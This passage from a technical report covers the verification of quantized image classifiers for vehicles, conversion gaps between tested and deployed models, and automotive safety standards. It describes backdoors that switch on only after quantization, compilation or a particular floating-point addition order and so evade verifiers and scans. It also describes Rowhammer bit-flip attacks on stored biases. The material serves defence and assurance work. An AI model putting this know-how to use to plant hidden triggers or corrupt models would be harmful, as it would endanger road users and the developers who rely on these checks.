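- They removed cases that cannot occur. If a neuron's value always stays within the permitted range, the query does not need to describe clipping.
- They gave each number only as many bits as it needs. Adding 784 products of 6-bit numbers could require 23 bits, but a sum that always stays between −500 and 900 needs only 11.
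- They reused multiplications. Once the query contains $3x$, it can obtain $6x$ by shifting the result one binary digit to the left.

They tested these on a 6-bit network for MNIST digits, which they say has hidden layers of 64 and 32 neurons and 52,650 parameters in total. The table shows the number of images for which the solver determined whether the network was robust.

| Largest change per pixel | Earlier method | With all three speed-ups |
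|---|---|---|
| 1 | 92 of 99 | 99 of 99 |
| 2 | 20 of 99 | 94 of 99 |
| 3 | 2 of 96 | 71 of 96 |
| 4 | 1 of 97 | 54 of 97 |

Among queries that finished, the median time fell from 2,798 seconds to 5. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, the new method solved 87% of the queries at a radius of 1 and 41% at a radius of 4.

Almost all of the gain came from removing impossible cases. The solver produced an answer for 318 images with all three speed-ups, but for only 88 without this one. Leaving out either of the others reduced that total by at most three. Henzinger and colleagues think the other two speed-ups interfere with the shortcuts that the solver tries first.

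### Replacing the solver

*QVIP* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) keeps the interval analysis but switches to integer linear programming, a standard technique for finding whole numbers that satisfy linear inequalities. It gives each possible output of a neuron its own yes-or-no variable and requires exactly one of them to be "yes". The "stop" neuron above has 16 possible outputs, but its interval leaves only 4, 5, 6 and 7, so four variables are enough.

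The table compares QVIP with the method of Henzinger and colleagues on three 6-bit networks that classify digits. It gives the share of images for which each method reached a verdict within two hours per image on a single processor thread.

| Hidden layers | Method | Radius 1 | Radius 2 | Radius 3 | Radius 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | Henzinger and colleagues | 100% | 93.9% | 72.9% | 54.6% |
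| 64 | QVIP | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 100 | Henzinger and colleagues | 83.7% | 22.0% | 4.2% | 0% |
| 100 | QVIP | 100% | 97.0% | 94.8% | 80.8% |
| 64 and 32 | Henzinger and colleagues | 42.0% | 6.1% | 0% | 0% |
| 64 and 32 | QVIP | 98.0% | 85.7% | 43.8% | 20.4% |

QVIP is clearly better, but adding a second hidden layer of only 32 neurons made it fail on most images at a radius of 4. Zhang and colleagues report network sizes of 858 to 894 neurons, but 784 of those are the pixels of the image.

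The first network came from Henzinger and colleagues, who say it has two hidden layers, but Zhang and colleagues list only one. If Zhang and colleagues are right, the earlier results are for a network that is easier to verify than it appears.

QVIP can also measure how robust the classifier is on a particular image by repeating the query at different radii. It uses binary search to find the largest safe radius, which is 3 in the two-neuron example.

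### Matching the rounding in PyTorch

The early verifiers assumed simple arithmetic in which every scale is a power of 2. PyTorch and TensorFlow, the most widely used software for building networks, allow any scale and add zero-points. Huang and colleagues built a verifier called EQV around this format:

$$y = \mathrm{clip}\Big(\mathrm{round}\Big(z_y + \frac{s_w s_x}{s_y}\sum_i (w_i - z_w)(x_i - z_x) + b\Big)\Big).$$

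Here $s$ and $z$ are the scales and zero-points of the weights, inputs and outputs. Two linear inequalities describe the rounding exactly, much as in the small query above.

EQV uses a gradient-based attack to search for counterexamples, interval analysis to search for quick proofs, and integer linear programming for the remaining images. The attack is most useful at large radii, where counterexamples are common, and interval analysis at small ones.

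Huang and colleagues quantized several digit classifiers with PyTorch's default settings and ran EQV on 100 images, with a limit of 30 minutes per image. The table gives the share of images on which EQV proved robustness.

| Hidden layers | Radius 4 | Radius 8 | Radius 12 | Radius 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 96% | 89% | 62% | 33% |
| 100 and 100 | 95% | 79% | 36% | 7% |
| 256 and 256 | 90% | 41% | 6% | 1% |
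| 512 and 512 | 88% | 16% | 1% | 0% |

The figures for large networks are low mostly because the methods ran out of time. On the largest network at a radius of 8, EQV found counterexamples for only 2% of the images and reached no verdict on 82%. Running the basic methods on 20 threads improved efficiency by less than 10%, and raising EQV's time limit from 5 to 30 minutes helped only marginally.

In *Verifying Quantized Neural Networks using SMT-Based Model Checking*, Sena, Song and colleagues (2021) start from the network's source code instead of a mathematical description. They add the permitted inputs to the code as assumptions and the required output as an assertion, then use general software-checking tools to look for a violation. This brings the proof closer to the program the device runs, but they report success only on networks with hundreds of neurons. Any of these kinds of proof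 applies to a chip only if the chip computes exactly what the verifier analysed.

### Training a network to be provable

Lechner and colleagues made proofs easier by changing how the network is trained. Their program computes the intervals for each training image and adds a penalty whenever a wrong class's highest score exceeds the right class's lowest. In the "stop" example, the penalty is 5 − 4 = 1. The network therefore learns weights that keep the intervals apart.

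The method worked well on simple images. An 8-bit convolutional network for digits had an accuracy of 99.2% on unmodified images, and the verifier proved that 95.6% of the test images were safe at a radius of 4, with a limit of 20 seconds per image. For Fashion-MNIST, the figures were 86.3% and 59.8%. These results were mostly due to training, since the full splitting method raised the share of images settled by less than one percentage point over intervals and PGD alone.

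The method failed on CIFAR-10, where the images are in colour and more varied. A network with 83.1% ordinary accuracy had no provably safe images, even at a radius of 1. The highest share of provably safe images at a radius of 4 was 22.4%, from a network that classified only 30.0% of ordinary images correctly. Lechner and colleagues attribute this to clipping, because the intervals became so wide that both ends reached the limits of the 8-bit range, where the gradient is zero and training stalls.

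### The distance to a production network

The largest conventionally trained 8-bit network with published exact proofs appears to be the 2023 network with two hidden layers of 512 neurons. The convolutional networks of Lechner and colleagues probably compute more activations, but their training made them unusually easy to verify. Verifiers for 1-bit networks are a separate line of work.

The number of weights in a network is a poor guide to how hard the network is to verify. Sena and colleagues found that verification time depends mainly on the number of non-linear steps. An integer network has one wherever it rounds and clips an activation. A convolutional network uses each weight at many positions in the image, so it has far more of these steps than a fully connected network with the same number of weights. The sizes below are derived from the networks' designs.

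| Network | Weights | Hidden activations per image |
|---|---|---|
| Largest digit network of Huang and colleagues | 0.67 million | 1,024 |
| ResNet20, for 32-by-32-pixel images | 0.27 million | 188,000 |
| ResNet-50, a common production network | 26 million | 9 million |

ResNet20 has fewer weights than the digit network but about 180 times as many activations, and ResNet-50 has almost 9,000 times as many. Exact methods leave most images undecided on the digit network at a radius of 8, so they can't realistically be used on either ResNet.

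Recent work has not closed this gap. In November 2026, Debbas, Goubault and Putot still described exact methods for integer networks as expensive and hard to scale (*Zonotopic Analysis of Quantization Error in Neural Networks*). Verification of full-precision networks is more mature and has an annual competition, which eight teams entered in 2025 (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*).

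Debbas and colleagues compute a guaranteed limit on how much quantization can change a network's scores. This limit is the $\eta$ in the margin test described earlier, so developers could use it to extend proofs from the more mature full-precision tools to the integer version.

Their method replaces intervals with zonotopes, shapes that record which values depend on the same inputs. In the "stop" example, subtracting the second sum from the first leaves $x_1 - 3$, which is always at least 6. "Stop" therefore still has the higher score after dividing by 4 and rounding down, so the proof that failed with intervals succeeds.

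The method was tested on aircraft collision-avoidance networks with five inputs and six hidden layers of 50 neurons. With a perturbation budget of 3/256, the range guaranteed to contain the quantization error had an average width of 1.4. With a budget of 26/256, about nine times larger, the average width was 706, about 500 times larger. The method is therefore useful only for small perturbations, even on these tiny networks.

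### What a proof around an image leaves out

Every result above concerns a finite set of test images, and a car will never record exactly those images. EQV's 88 successes out of 100 randomly chosen digits suggest that the same proof would work for roughly 80% to 93% of new digits from the same source. This statistical estimate is not a guarantee for any particular new image, and it does not apply to pictures taken in different weather or with a different camera.

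A car could in principle try to prove, for each frame as it arrives, that every image within the attacker's budget of that frame has the same label. If the proof succeeded, an attacker who stayed within that budget could not have changed the label. Exact methods can take more than 30 minutes per image, while a camera may deliver 30 frames a second. Interval analysis takes about as much computation as running the network twice, but it succeeds mainly on networks trained for it, and those networks lost most of their accuracy on colour photographs.

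Many physical changes also fall outside any small pixel budget. If a stop sign moves by one pixel, a red pixel with a green value of 30 may become part of a white letter with a green value of 250, and a proof for a radius of 8 does not cover a change of 220. Shadows and glare can cause changes just as large.

Solvers can handle some of these cases if someone describes them precisely. For example, QVIP can limit how many pixels change instead of how much each one changes, which is closer to what a sticker does to an image. But then any pixel may take any value, so the intervals start at their full width and eliminate few cases. Such proofs would be much harder to obtain, because the methods above got their speed mainly from interval analysis.

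Finally, a robust classifier can still be wrong. One that labelled every image "stop" would satisfy the property at the start of this section for every image and every radius. Zhang and colleagues therefore left out images that the network misclassified before any attack. This helps only if the test labels are correct. If a worn "80" sign is mislabelled as "30" and the network also outputs "30", a proof of robustness shows that it will still output "30" after small changes to the image.

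## Differences between the model that was tested and the model on the chip

A proof or test result applies to a deployed model only if the chip performs the same computation that the verifier or tester analysed. Converting a classifier for the chip usually changes its scores in predictable ways, and integer results are easier to reproduce than floating-point ones. But researchers have built networks that behave well when tested and badly after conversion. Others have cut a network's accuracy to the level of random guessing by flipping a few bits in its memory.

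### From the trained file to the running program

A trained network usually goes through four steps before it runs on a device, although one tool may combine several of them.

| Step | What happens | What can change |
|---|---|---|
| Export | Software writes the network's operations and weights to a file that other tools can read | One operation can turn into a similar but different one |
| Quantization | A tool converts weights and activations to integers | Any class score, through rounding and clipping |
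| Compilation | A compiler merges operations and picks instructions for the chip | The order of additions, the rounding rule and the precision of single layers |
| Loading | The device copies the program and weights into memory | Single bits, through a hardware fault or an attack |

Chen, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Your Compiler is Backdooring Your Model*, give a small example of merging. A network computes the left-hand side below in several operations, and the compiler replaces them with the right-hand side:

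$$\frac{(0.1x + 0.3) - 0.1}{\sqrt{1.0}} \;\rightarrow\; 0.1x + 0.2.$$

The two expressions are equal in algebra, but a computer can give results that differ in the last digits because it rounds after every operation and cannot store 0.1 or 0.2 exactly in binary.

Some changes are faults in the conversion software. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ProCerDCL*, reproduced two in Torch-TensorRT, which converts PyTorch networks for Nvidia's TensorRT compiler. In the first, the converter replaced smooth interpolation between pixels with a copy of the nearest pixel, which changed the predicted labels of 52 out of 10,000 handwritten digits. Accuracy therefore changed by at most 0.52 percentage points. The second fault affected a vision transformer in 16-bit floating point and changed 1,942 of 10,000 predicted labels, which any accuracy test would have exposed.

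### Why the order of additions matters

A double-precision number (64 bits) can represent every whole number up to $2^{53}$, or 9,007,199,254,740,992. Just above that, it can represent only every second one. Adding 1 to $2^{53}$ gives a number the format cannot hold, so the computer rounds it back to $2^{53}$. The same three numbers then have two different sums:

$$(2^{53} + 1) - 2^{53} = 0, \qquad (2^{53} - 2^{53}) + 1 = 1.$$

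In 32-bit floating point, this already happens at $2^{24}$, or 16,777,216. Activations are rarely that large, but long sums of ordinary numbers lose small amounts in the same way. A processor that divides a sum among many cores adds the numbers in a different order from one that works from left to right. The order can also depend on the software library and how many images the processor handles at once.

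Compiling an ordinary network barely changes its output. Chen and colleagues ran 100 images through each of three networks before and after compilation, using three compilers and two kinds of processor. The scores changed in every setting, but by less than a millionth, and every label stayed the same.

Changing the batch size occasionally changes a label. Li, Zhang and colleagues ran TensorRT programs on the same noisy images both in batches of 256 and one at a time. For a digit classifier, 4 of 25,088 labels differed. A developer who tests in large batches on a workstation therefore does not run quite the same calculation as a car that processes one frame at a time.

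Compilation can change an input's label only when two classes have almost equal scores. Chen and colleagues searched for such near-ties in 100 of the most popular models on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, and in 31 of them found inputs whose label depended on compilation. The added risk is limited, because an attacker who can bring an image that close to the boundary between two classes can usually push it across without relying on the compiler.

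### Verifiers that missed a planted backdoor

Even a rare difference matters for a mathematical proof. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) shows that a verifier's correct conclusion about a network's formula can be false for the program that computes it.

Their proof uses a sum of three numbers. An interval-based verifier adds them in one order, rounding the lower end down and the upper end up. The interval always contains the exact sum and the result of any computer that adds in the same order. For $(1 + 1) + 2^{53}$, every step is exact, so both ends of the interval are $2^{53} + 2$. A computer that starts with $2^{53}$ loses each 1 to rounding and ends with $2^{53}$, which is outside the interval.

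Every layer of a network computes sums, so the problem carries over to whole networks. More elaborate methods have the same problem, because for a sum of fixed numbers they reduce to intervals or to slightly wider ones. Sorting the numbers first does not help either, because adding them in decreasing order does not always give the lowest possible result. Szász and colleagues suspect that finding the order that gives the lowest or highest result is NP-hard.

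They then used the proof to build an attack, adding neurons to a digit classifier with 98.11% accuracy. These neurons compute sums like the one above and use the result to detect which environment the network is running in. In some environments the result switches on a backdoor, a hidden behaviour planted in the network. Here the backdoor changed the labels, and accuracy fell to 0.11%.

Two versions reacted to the precision of the arithmetic, one to 32 bits and the other to 64, and three reacted to the order of additions. The researchers ran the order-based versions in eight environments, which combined two software libraries, two kinds of processor and batches of one or ten images. They also tested eight verifiers: MIPVerify, MN-BaB, β-CROWN, GCP-CROWN, DeepPoly, RefinePoly, DeepZ and RefineZono. Each verifier received the three order-based versions and the precision-based version that targeted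 the precision the verifier did not use.

| What switches on the backdoor | Environments where it was active | Verifiers that detected it |
|---|---|---|
| Precision (32 or 64 bits) | The targeted precision | 0 of 8 |
| Order of additions, easy to detect | 5 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
| Order of additions, harder to detect | 1 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Order of additions, hardest to detect | 0 of 8 | 0 of 8 |

With PyTorch on a graphics processor, the first of the order-based networks classified 98.11% of images correctly in batches of ten but 0.11% when given one at a time. DeepPoly, RefinePoly, DeepZ and RefineZono detected the harder version, but Szász and colleagues attribute this to luck because the methods do not guarantee detection. The hardest version never became active, so the failures on it show a gap in the guarantee but not a successful attack.

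*Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) tested a verifier that compares the winning class's lead with the network's Lipschitz constant. For three normally trained image classifiers, a search at the usual perturbation budgets found no image that the verifier had wrongly declared robust. Murray then added huge constants to one layer and cancelled them in the next, which leaves the network's formula almost unchanged but greatly increases the rounding error. In these altered networks, the search disproved 0.25% of the verifier's guarantees for handwritten digits and 7.9% of those for CIFAR-10.

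Murray also built a verifier that allows for floating-point rounding. It rejected every guarantee that the search had refuted. Allowing for rounding reduced the share of images it could prove robust from 95.7% to 95.5% for digits and from 46.1% to 18.9% for CIFAR-10. Measuring the network's actual rounding error in higher precision beforehand raised the CIFAR-10 figure to 33.0%.

Rounding therefore seems to be a minor threat to proofs about a network the developer trained, but a serious one if the network came from an untrusted supplier.

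### What integer arithmetic settles

The order of additions cannot affect an integer sum as long as each total fits in the register, because the chip then stores it exactly. The 32-bit registers described earlier have ample room for a ResNet-50, whose longest sum has only 4,608 products.

The order of addition can change the result when a register is too small to hold a running total. Some processors replace a total that is too large with the register's maximum value. In an 8-bit register with a maximum of 127, 100 + 50 − 60 would then give 127 − 60 = 67, but 100 − 60 + 50 would give the correct 90.

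The tested model and the chip also have to use the same rounding rule. After each sum, the chip scales the total down to 8 bits. If the result is 2.5, one chip may round it up to 3 while another rounds it to the nearest even number, 2, so their next layers receive different inputs. Some of the verifiers in the previous section model rounding down and others model rounding to the nearest integer, so a proof carries over to a chip only if the verifier and the chip use the same rule.

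Quantization makes proofs harder, because a solver has to account for every rounding step, but it makes the deployed model easier to specify exactly. A fixed integer program has one correct output for each image on any chip that follows the same rules, so a developer can compare the chip's output with a reference bit by bit and treat any difference as a fault. With floating point, the developer has to tolerate small differences and may miss a real fault among them.

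### Where floating point remains

Many "8-bit" products still do part of the work in floating point. They often resize images before the integer network starts and convert scores to probabilities after it ends. Operations that the accelerator does not support may run on the CPU. PyTorch stores the biases of its quantized layers as either 32-bit integers or 32-bit floating-point numbers, according to *Bit-Flip Attacks on Quantized Neural Networks without Knowledge of Model Parameters* (Abumandour, Ramichetty and colleagues, 2026). Developers also often leave some transformer operations, such as layer normalization, in floating point.

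A single floating-point layer is enough to prevent exact reproducibility. If the layer's output changes in the last digit, the next integer layer may round it to a different value, turning a difference of a billionth into a full quantization step. This may be one reason Rehman and Shafique's brain-signal classifiers sometimes gave different labels on the chip and in simulation.

*Lazy Arithmetic using Systolic Arrays for Closing the Verification Gap* (Kushner, McCleeary and Brain, 2026) proposes a kind of arithmetic that computes the most significant part of each number first and stops once the next decision is certain. For instance, a neuron that replaces negative values with zero can discard a result as soon as it is known to be negative. In one example network, convolutional layers needed only the first block of digits in 99.6% of comparisons and never more than two blocks. Layers that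 pick the largest of several values needed up to 1,151 blocks when two values were exactly equal. The software exists, but the hardware that would make it fast is unfinished.

### Comparing two versions under random noise

A developer who cannot prove that two versions of a network agree can estimate how often they disagree. ProCerDCL, the tool that Li, Zhang and colleagues built, adds random noise to an image, runs the original and the compiled network on the result, and records whether the labels differ. It repeats this until the evidence supports one of two conclusions or it reaches a fixed limit. There are three possible verdicts:

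- **Yes:** the probability of disagreement is at most the chosen threshold.
- **No:** the probability is above the threshold plus a chosen margin.
- **None:** the evidence is insufficient for either conclusion.

The developer also sets the maximum probability of a wrong "yes" and of a wrong "no", each 1% by default. The number of samples needed to support such a claim belongs in the assurance case.

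The main experiment covered 21 combinations of network and dataset, with 20 images and two compilers for each, for a total of 840 checks. The threshold was one disagreement per 1,000 noisy images. ProCerDCL returned "yes" 817 times, "none" 19 times and "no" 4 times, after a median of 13,312 noisy images per check. All of these programs ran in 32-bit floating point, so the result is good evidence about compilation but not about quantization.

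The check can find faults that tests on ordinary images miss. The researchers changed the weights of one layer by 20%, as a faulty compiler might. Only 1 of 1,000 labels for ordinary images changed, but ProCerDCL returned "no" for 16 of 30 images. In the test of the faulty interpolation, it returned "no" for all 30 images before the repair and "yes" for all 30 after it. With the faulty vision transformer, it returned "yes" for 3 of 30 images, because the fault hardly affected noisy versions of those three. The result therefore depends on which images a developer checks.

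### How an 8-bit program can pass one test and fail another

In a separate experiment, Li, Zhang and colleagues measured how much random noise two real 8-bit TensorRT programs tolerate before more than 1% of noisy images get a new label. Using ProCerDCL, they found a tolerable noise level for 100 of 100 images with one program and 99 of 100 with the other. Yet a deliberate attack succeeded on 55.3% of 300 images with one program and 65.3% with the other. The experiment did not compare two versions of a network.

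Both results can be true because random noise almost never points in the most harmful direction. Suppose the nearest wrong label for a 32-by-32-pixel colour image lies at a distance of 1, measured as total change, beyond a flat boundary. An attacker who knows the direction needs a change of length 1. A random change of length $r$ is spread over 3,072 pixel values, and the part of it that points towards the boundary is typically only

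$$\frac{r}{\sqrt{3072}} \approx \frac{r}{55}.$$

When random noise has length 20, the part of it that points toward the decision boundary typically has length 0.36. That part must be almost three times as long to reach the boundary, which happens in about 0.3% of samples. The image therefore passes a test that allows 1% of noisy samples to be misclassified, although an attack of length 1 is enough to reach the boundary.

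Real boundaries are not flat, and the measured gap was smaller than it would be for flat ones. In simulated 8-bit networks, the tolerated noise rose by 3.8 to 6.5 units for each additional unit that the attack needed. In the main experiments, the researchers measured noise tolerance only on images for which the attack had succeeded. If they did the same for the 8-bit programs, nearly every image in that test failed under attack but passed with noise.

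The noise level is also a poor check of the conversion. In the floating-point experiments, it was almost identical before and after compilation, and at least 95% of the noisy images that got a new label from the compiled network also got one from the original. To test quantization, a developer would have to repeat the 840 comparisons with 8-bit programs.

### Backdoors that quantization switches on

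In the usual kind of backdoor, an attacker trains a network to give a chosen label whenever a particular pattern, the trigger, appears in the image. For example, a small square on a stop sign could make the network classify the sign as "speed limit 80". Developers can scan a network for backdoors before they use it, but a scan of the full-precision model misses a backdoor that becomes active only after quantization.

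An attacker can train a network that behaves well at full precision but badly once it is quantized. Each stored integer stands for a range of real numbers, so many full-precision networks round to the same integer network, and some of them can behave well even when the integer network does not. Hong and colleagues published an attack of this kind, Qu-ANTI-zation, in 2021, and Ma and colleagues later made such attacks more reliable across different quantization methods. The attacker has to control the training, so the danger is mainly to developers who download a network or pay someone else to train it.

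*Quantization as a Malicious Task* (Yang, Tsai and Yu, 2026) measured the 2021 attack and several defences. The table gives results for MobileNetV2, a network designed for small devices, on CIFAR-10. "Trigger works" is the share of images with the trigger that received the attacker's label.

| Defence | Accuracy, 8 bits | Trigger works, 8 bits | Accuracy, 4 bits | Trigger works, 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
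| None | 86.4% | 96.7% | 67.9% | 97.9% |
| Random noise on the weights | 66.2% | 34.6% | 71.1% | 93.3% |
| EFRAP | 88.3% | 1.3% | 85.1% | 1.5% |
| LAC | 88.2% | 1.3% | 85.5% | 1.3% |
| QVec | 89.0% | 5.2% | 79.6% | 11.1% |

EFRAP changes how the weights are rounded, and LAC corrects shifts in the activations. QVec, the method that Yang and colleagues propose, measures how far quantization moves each weight and first moves the weight the opposite way:

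$$W' = W - \alpha\,\big(Q(W) - W\big).$$

Here $W$ is the original weights, $Q(W)$ the rounded weights, and $\alpha$ the strength of the correction. The weight of −0.312 from the first section rounds to −0.310 on a grid with steps of 0.005. With $\alpha = 1$, QVec changes it to −0.314, which rounds to −0.315. Weights close to the midpoint between two grid values therefore round to the other value, while the rest round as before. This disturbs the rounding pattern the attacker relied on.

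Both older defences suppress the trigger better than QVec in the table, although Yang and colleagues describe QVec as consistently effective. QVec did better on Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, where it cut the trigger's success rate on an 8-bit ResNet-18 to 1.5%, compared with about 7% for the other two, but its accuracy was about 4 points lower. QVec may also do worse in practice, because the published procedure picks the value of $\alpha$ that suppresses the trigger most, and a real defender would not know the trigger.

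The attack works in more than one laboratory's setup. *Theory of Minimal Weight Perturbations in Deep Networks* (2026) reports a trigger success rate above 90% at 8 bits for another network on CIFAR-10. Yet most tests of backdoor defences still use full-precision models, according to *Quantization Blindspots* (2025).

Compilation can also switch on a backdoor. Chen and colleagues built networks that amplify the tiny numerical differences between the original and the compiled program. Before compilation, the trigger had no more effect than chance, and four backdoor detectors found nothing. After compilation with unmodified commercial software, the trigger worked every time. The labels of ordinary images did not change, so comparing the two versions on ordinary test images would have shown no difference in labels.

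Developers scanning for backdoors have to examine the quantized and compiled program as well as the full-precision model. Retraining a downloaded network or choosing a different rounding method may disrupt a backdoor attack, but the developer would have to test this.

### Flipped bits in stored weights

A network can also change after it is installed. Radiation occasionally flips a bit in a chip's memory, and an attacker can sometimes cause flips on purpose. In one method, Rowhammer, the attacker accesses some rows of a memory chip so often that bits in neighbouring rows flip.

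Quantization limits how much a flipped bit can change a weight. In 32-bit floating point, one flipped bit can turn 0.5 into a number with 39 digits. In an 8-bit weight, one flipped bit changes the stored integer by at most 128. For example, a stored value of −62, which stands for −0.310, would become 66, which stands for 0.330.

An attacker who chooses the bits carefully can still do great harm. In 2019, Rakin, He and Fan introduced a search that uses the network's gradients to find the most damaging bits. Abumandour and colleagues cite a later result in which such a search ruined a quantized ResNet-20 with an average of 28 flips, or 541 when the weights had only 1 bit each. The attacker has to know the exact weights and flip exactly the chosen bits.

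Abumandour and colleagues found that the biases are an easier target. They stay at 32 bits when the weights are quantized to 8. In the first section's example, one unit of a bias represents 0.00005, so flipping the second-highest bit would change the bias by about 54,000, while the layer's outputs span a range of only about 5. The affected channel would then output its highest or lowest value for every image.

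In ResNet-18, flipping one random bit in these high-precision values lowered accuracy by a median of 75 percentage points, while flipping one in the 8-bit weights usually had no effect. The attacker needs to know the network's structure but not its weights. The researchers carried out the full attack with Rowhammer on an Intel server, using a program without special privileges.

| Network | Accuracy before | Median accuracy after | Accuracy from guessing |
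|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-8 | 78.0% | 11.1% | 11.2% |
| ResNet-18 | 95.9% | 10.1% | 11.2% |
| ResNet-50 | 96.1% | 13.4% | 11.2% |
| DenseNet-121 | 82.2% | 11.5% | 11.2% |
| MobileNetV1 (person detection) | 85.4% | 50.2% | 50.0% |

Using fewer bits for the weights did not protect the model, because the biases were still stored in 32 bits. In simulated attacks on a ResNet-18 with 4-bit weights and activations, 94.6% of runs ended with accuracy no better than random guessing.

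The attack is less practical against a car than against a shared server. The attacker's program has to run on the same machine as the model, and the biases have to be stored in ordinary memory chips that are prone to bit flips. Abumandour and colleagues did not test accelerators that keep the biases in on-chip memory. The attack also ruins accuracy on all images, which a simple self-test with a few stored pictures would reveal. Changing the model's answer for one particular sign would take more precise flips.

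Several published countermeasures fail against this attack. One limits each layer's activations to the range seen in training, but an 8-bit network already clips them to nearly the same range, and the attack succeeded just as often. Another takes each prediction from a randomly chosen layer, so that damage in one place affects only some predictions, but it raised the median number of bit flips needed for ResNet-18 only from 4 to 6. Many checks of stored parameters cover the weights but leave out the biases.

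Keeping each program's memory physically separate would stop Rowhammer attacks between programs. One such design, Citadel, uses 7.2% more memory on average. Kushner and colleagues propose computing the most significant digits three times, so that a single flip cannot change the result. A less demanding option for embedded devices may be to store spare copies of the biases and scales and compare them regularly. In the six convolutional networks that Abumandour and colleagues tested, the high-precision values made up 0.2% to 9.7% of the parameter bits, so two extra copies would add at most about a fifth to the memory for parameters.

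Checksums over all the parameters would also detect bit flips if the device recomputed them while running, not only at start-up. They would not detect a backdoor, because the weights of a sabotaged network are exactly the ones its maker intended.

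## What standards and regulators require before deployment

A flipped bit, a compiler fault and a sticker can all cause a car to misclassify a "30" sign as "80", but they fall under different standards. Most of these standards are voluntary, and none appears to set a minimum robust accuracy. The EU's AI Act mentions adversarial attacks, but its requirements do not apply directly to cars. Regulators mostly leave manufacturers to show that their vehicles are safe enough.

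### Five causes of one wrong speed limit

If a car adjusts its speed to the signs it reads and its classifier labels a "30" sign as "80", the cause of the error determines which standard or regulation applies.

| Cause of the wrong label | Main document | Subject | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| A bit flips in a stored bias | ISO 26262 | Hardware and software faults | Voluntary |
| The compiler uses the wrong rounding rule | ISO 26262 | Hardware and software faults | Voluntary |
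| Low sun washes out the sign | ISO 21448 | Functions that work as built but not well enough | Voluntary |
| The training images included too few dirty signs | ISO/PAS 8800 | Machine learning | Voluntary |
| An attacker sticks a pattern on the sign | ISO/SAE 21434 and UN Regulation 155 | Cyberattack | Voluntary standard, binding regulation |

Carmakers often write the voluntary standards into contracts, so chip and software suppliers may have little choice but to follow them. The standards also overlap. According to *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025), a manufacturer first decides which parts of an AI system ISO 26262 already covers and which need the additions in ISO/PAS 8800.

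### Faults and poor performance

ISO 26262 requires stricter development for hazards that carry more risk. Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues (2026), in *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features*, explain the three ratings that engineers give each hazard. Severity runs from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (life-threatening injuries that the victim may not survive), exposure from E1 (very unlikely) to E4 (very likely), and controllability from C0 (generally controllable) to C3 (hard or impossible to control). The three ratings together determine a safety integrity level from A to D, with D the strictest. Low-risk combinations are labelled QM (quality management) instead, and the standard adds no safety requirements for them.

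For the misread speed limit, an engineer might choose severity S2 and exposure E3. If an attentive driver can brake, the controllability is C1 and the result is QM. In a driverless car, the same error has a controllability of C3 and gets level B. Only the driverless car's developer has to meet the standard's safety requirements for this error, even though both cars use the same classifier.

These requirements suit flipped bits, because engineers can add memory that detects and corrects such errors. They are less suited to ordinary classification errors. *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025) describes the safety work behind BMW's first system that lets drivers take their eyes off the road. According to the paper, ISO 26262 treats a function's specification as safe and calls for engineers to resolve every error they find. Developers cannot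 resolve every error in a vision system. A classifier with 99% accuracy misreads one sign in a hundred even when its hardware and software work as intended.

ISO 21448 covers this second kind of failure. Engineers look for conditions that trigger mistakes, such as low sun, and decide how much remaining risk is acceptable. A common criterion is that the system must be no more dangerous than a competent human driver. Engineers also keep collecting data after the car goes on sale.

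A classifier whose hazards are rated QM under ISO 26262 can still need a risk assessment under ISO 21448. Abbaspour and colleagues at Qualcomm give the example of a perception module that mistakes an ordinary road for the motorway beside it, so the car wrongly offers hands-off driving. They rate the hazard's severity S2, exposure E2 and controllability C2, which gives QM. ISO 21448 still requires a risk assessment because severity and controllability are both above zero. By the same reasoning, a sign classifier in a driver-assistance system needs one too.

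### Which standard covers a sticker

Tape on a road sign can look the same to a camera whether a child stuck it there or an attacker designed it. ISO 21448 covers the child's tape as a road condition but excludes cybersecurity threats, so the attacker's tape falls under a different standard and, in many companies, is handled by a different department.

*Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) describes ISO/SAE 21434 as covering cybersecurity over a vehicle's whole life, from threat analysis to security goals and verification. For each threat, engineers rate the possible damage and the effort an attack would take, including time, skill, inside knowledge, access and equipment. Then they decide whether to reduce the risk or accept it. For example, an attack that uses a sticker on a road sign takes some skill, but the materials are cheap and anyone can reach the sign.

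It is unclear whether an adversarial sticker counts as a cyberattack, since it changes the scene and leaves the car's electronics untouched. ISO/SAE 21434 also covers the protection of a vehicle's functions, so a manufacturer can reasonably include sticker attacks, but one that reads the standard narrowly could leave them out.

UN Regulation 155 is binding in the countries that apply it, including EU members. It requires manufacturers to have a certified cybersecurity management system and a risk assessment for each vehicle type. The regulation's annex of threats mostly covers networks, software updates and stored data. It mentions interference with sensors but not altered road signs, so the treatment of altered signs depends largely on how each approval authority reads a manufacturer's risk assessment. Other authorities get a chance to object. According to a summary on GlobalAutoRegs, a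 website on vehicle regulation, guidance calls for the approving authority to share its cybersecurity file with them at least 14 days before a first approval.

Two drafts would address sticker attacks more directly. ISO is developing a table for rating the difficulty of attacks on image recognition, with autonomous driving as one of its uses. ICCC, a security certification conference, apparently lists this project as ISO/IEC 25959. A draft evaluation text on the website of BSI, the British standards body, advises laboratories to concentrate on physical attacks that have worked in the real world and spend little time on digital ones. For high-risk uses such as driving, it recommends white-box attacks by someone who also knows the training data and the defences.

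That advice would exclude most published evidence on quantized classifiers, which comes from digital attacks. It would also help only if the laboratory received the deployed model, not just the full-precision weights.

### The lifecycle in ISO/PAS 8800

ISO published its specification for AI in road vehicles in December 2024. It is a "publicly available specification", which ISO can issue faster than a full standard, and ISO already lists it as due for revision.

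Anyone hoping for a pass mark will be disappointed. The introduction to ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024) explains that uses of AI vary too much, and the technology changes too fast, for detailed requirements that would guarantee an acceptably low risk. The document instead gives principles for building an assurance argument for each project. Its lifecycle has these main parts:

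1. **Assurance argument.** The developer plans which claims about safety the evidence has to support.
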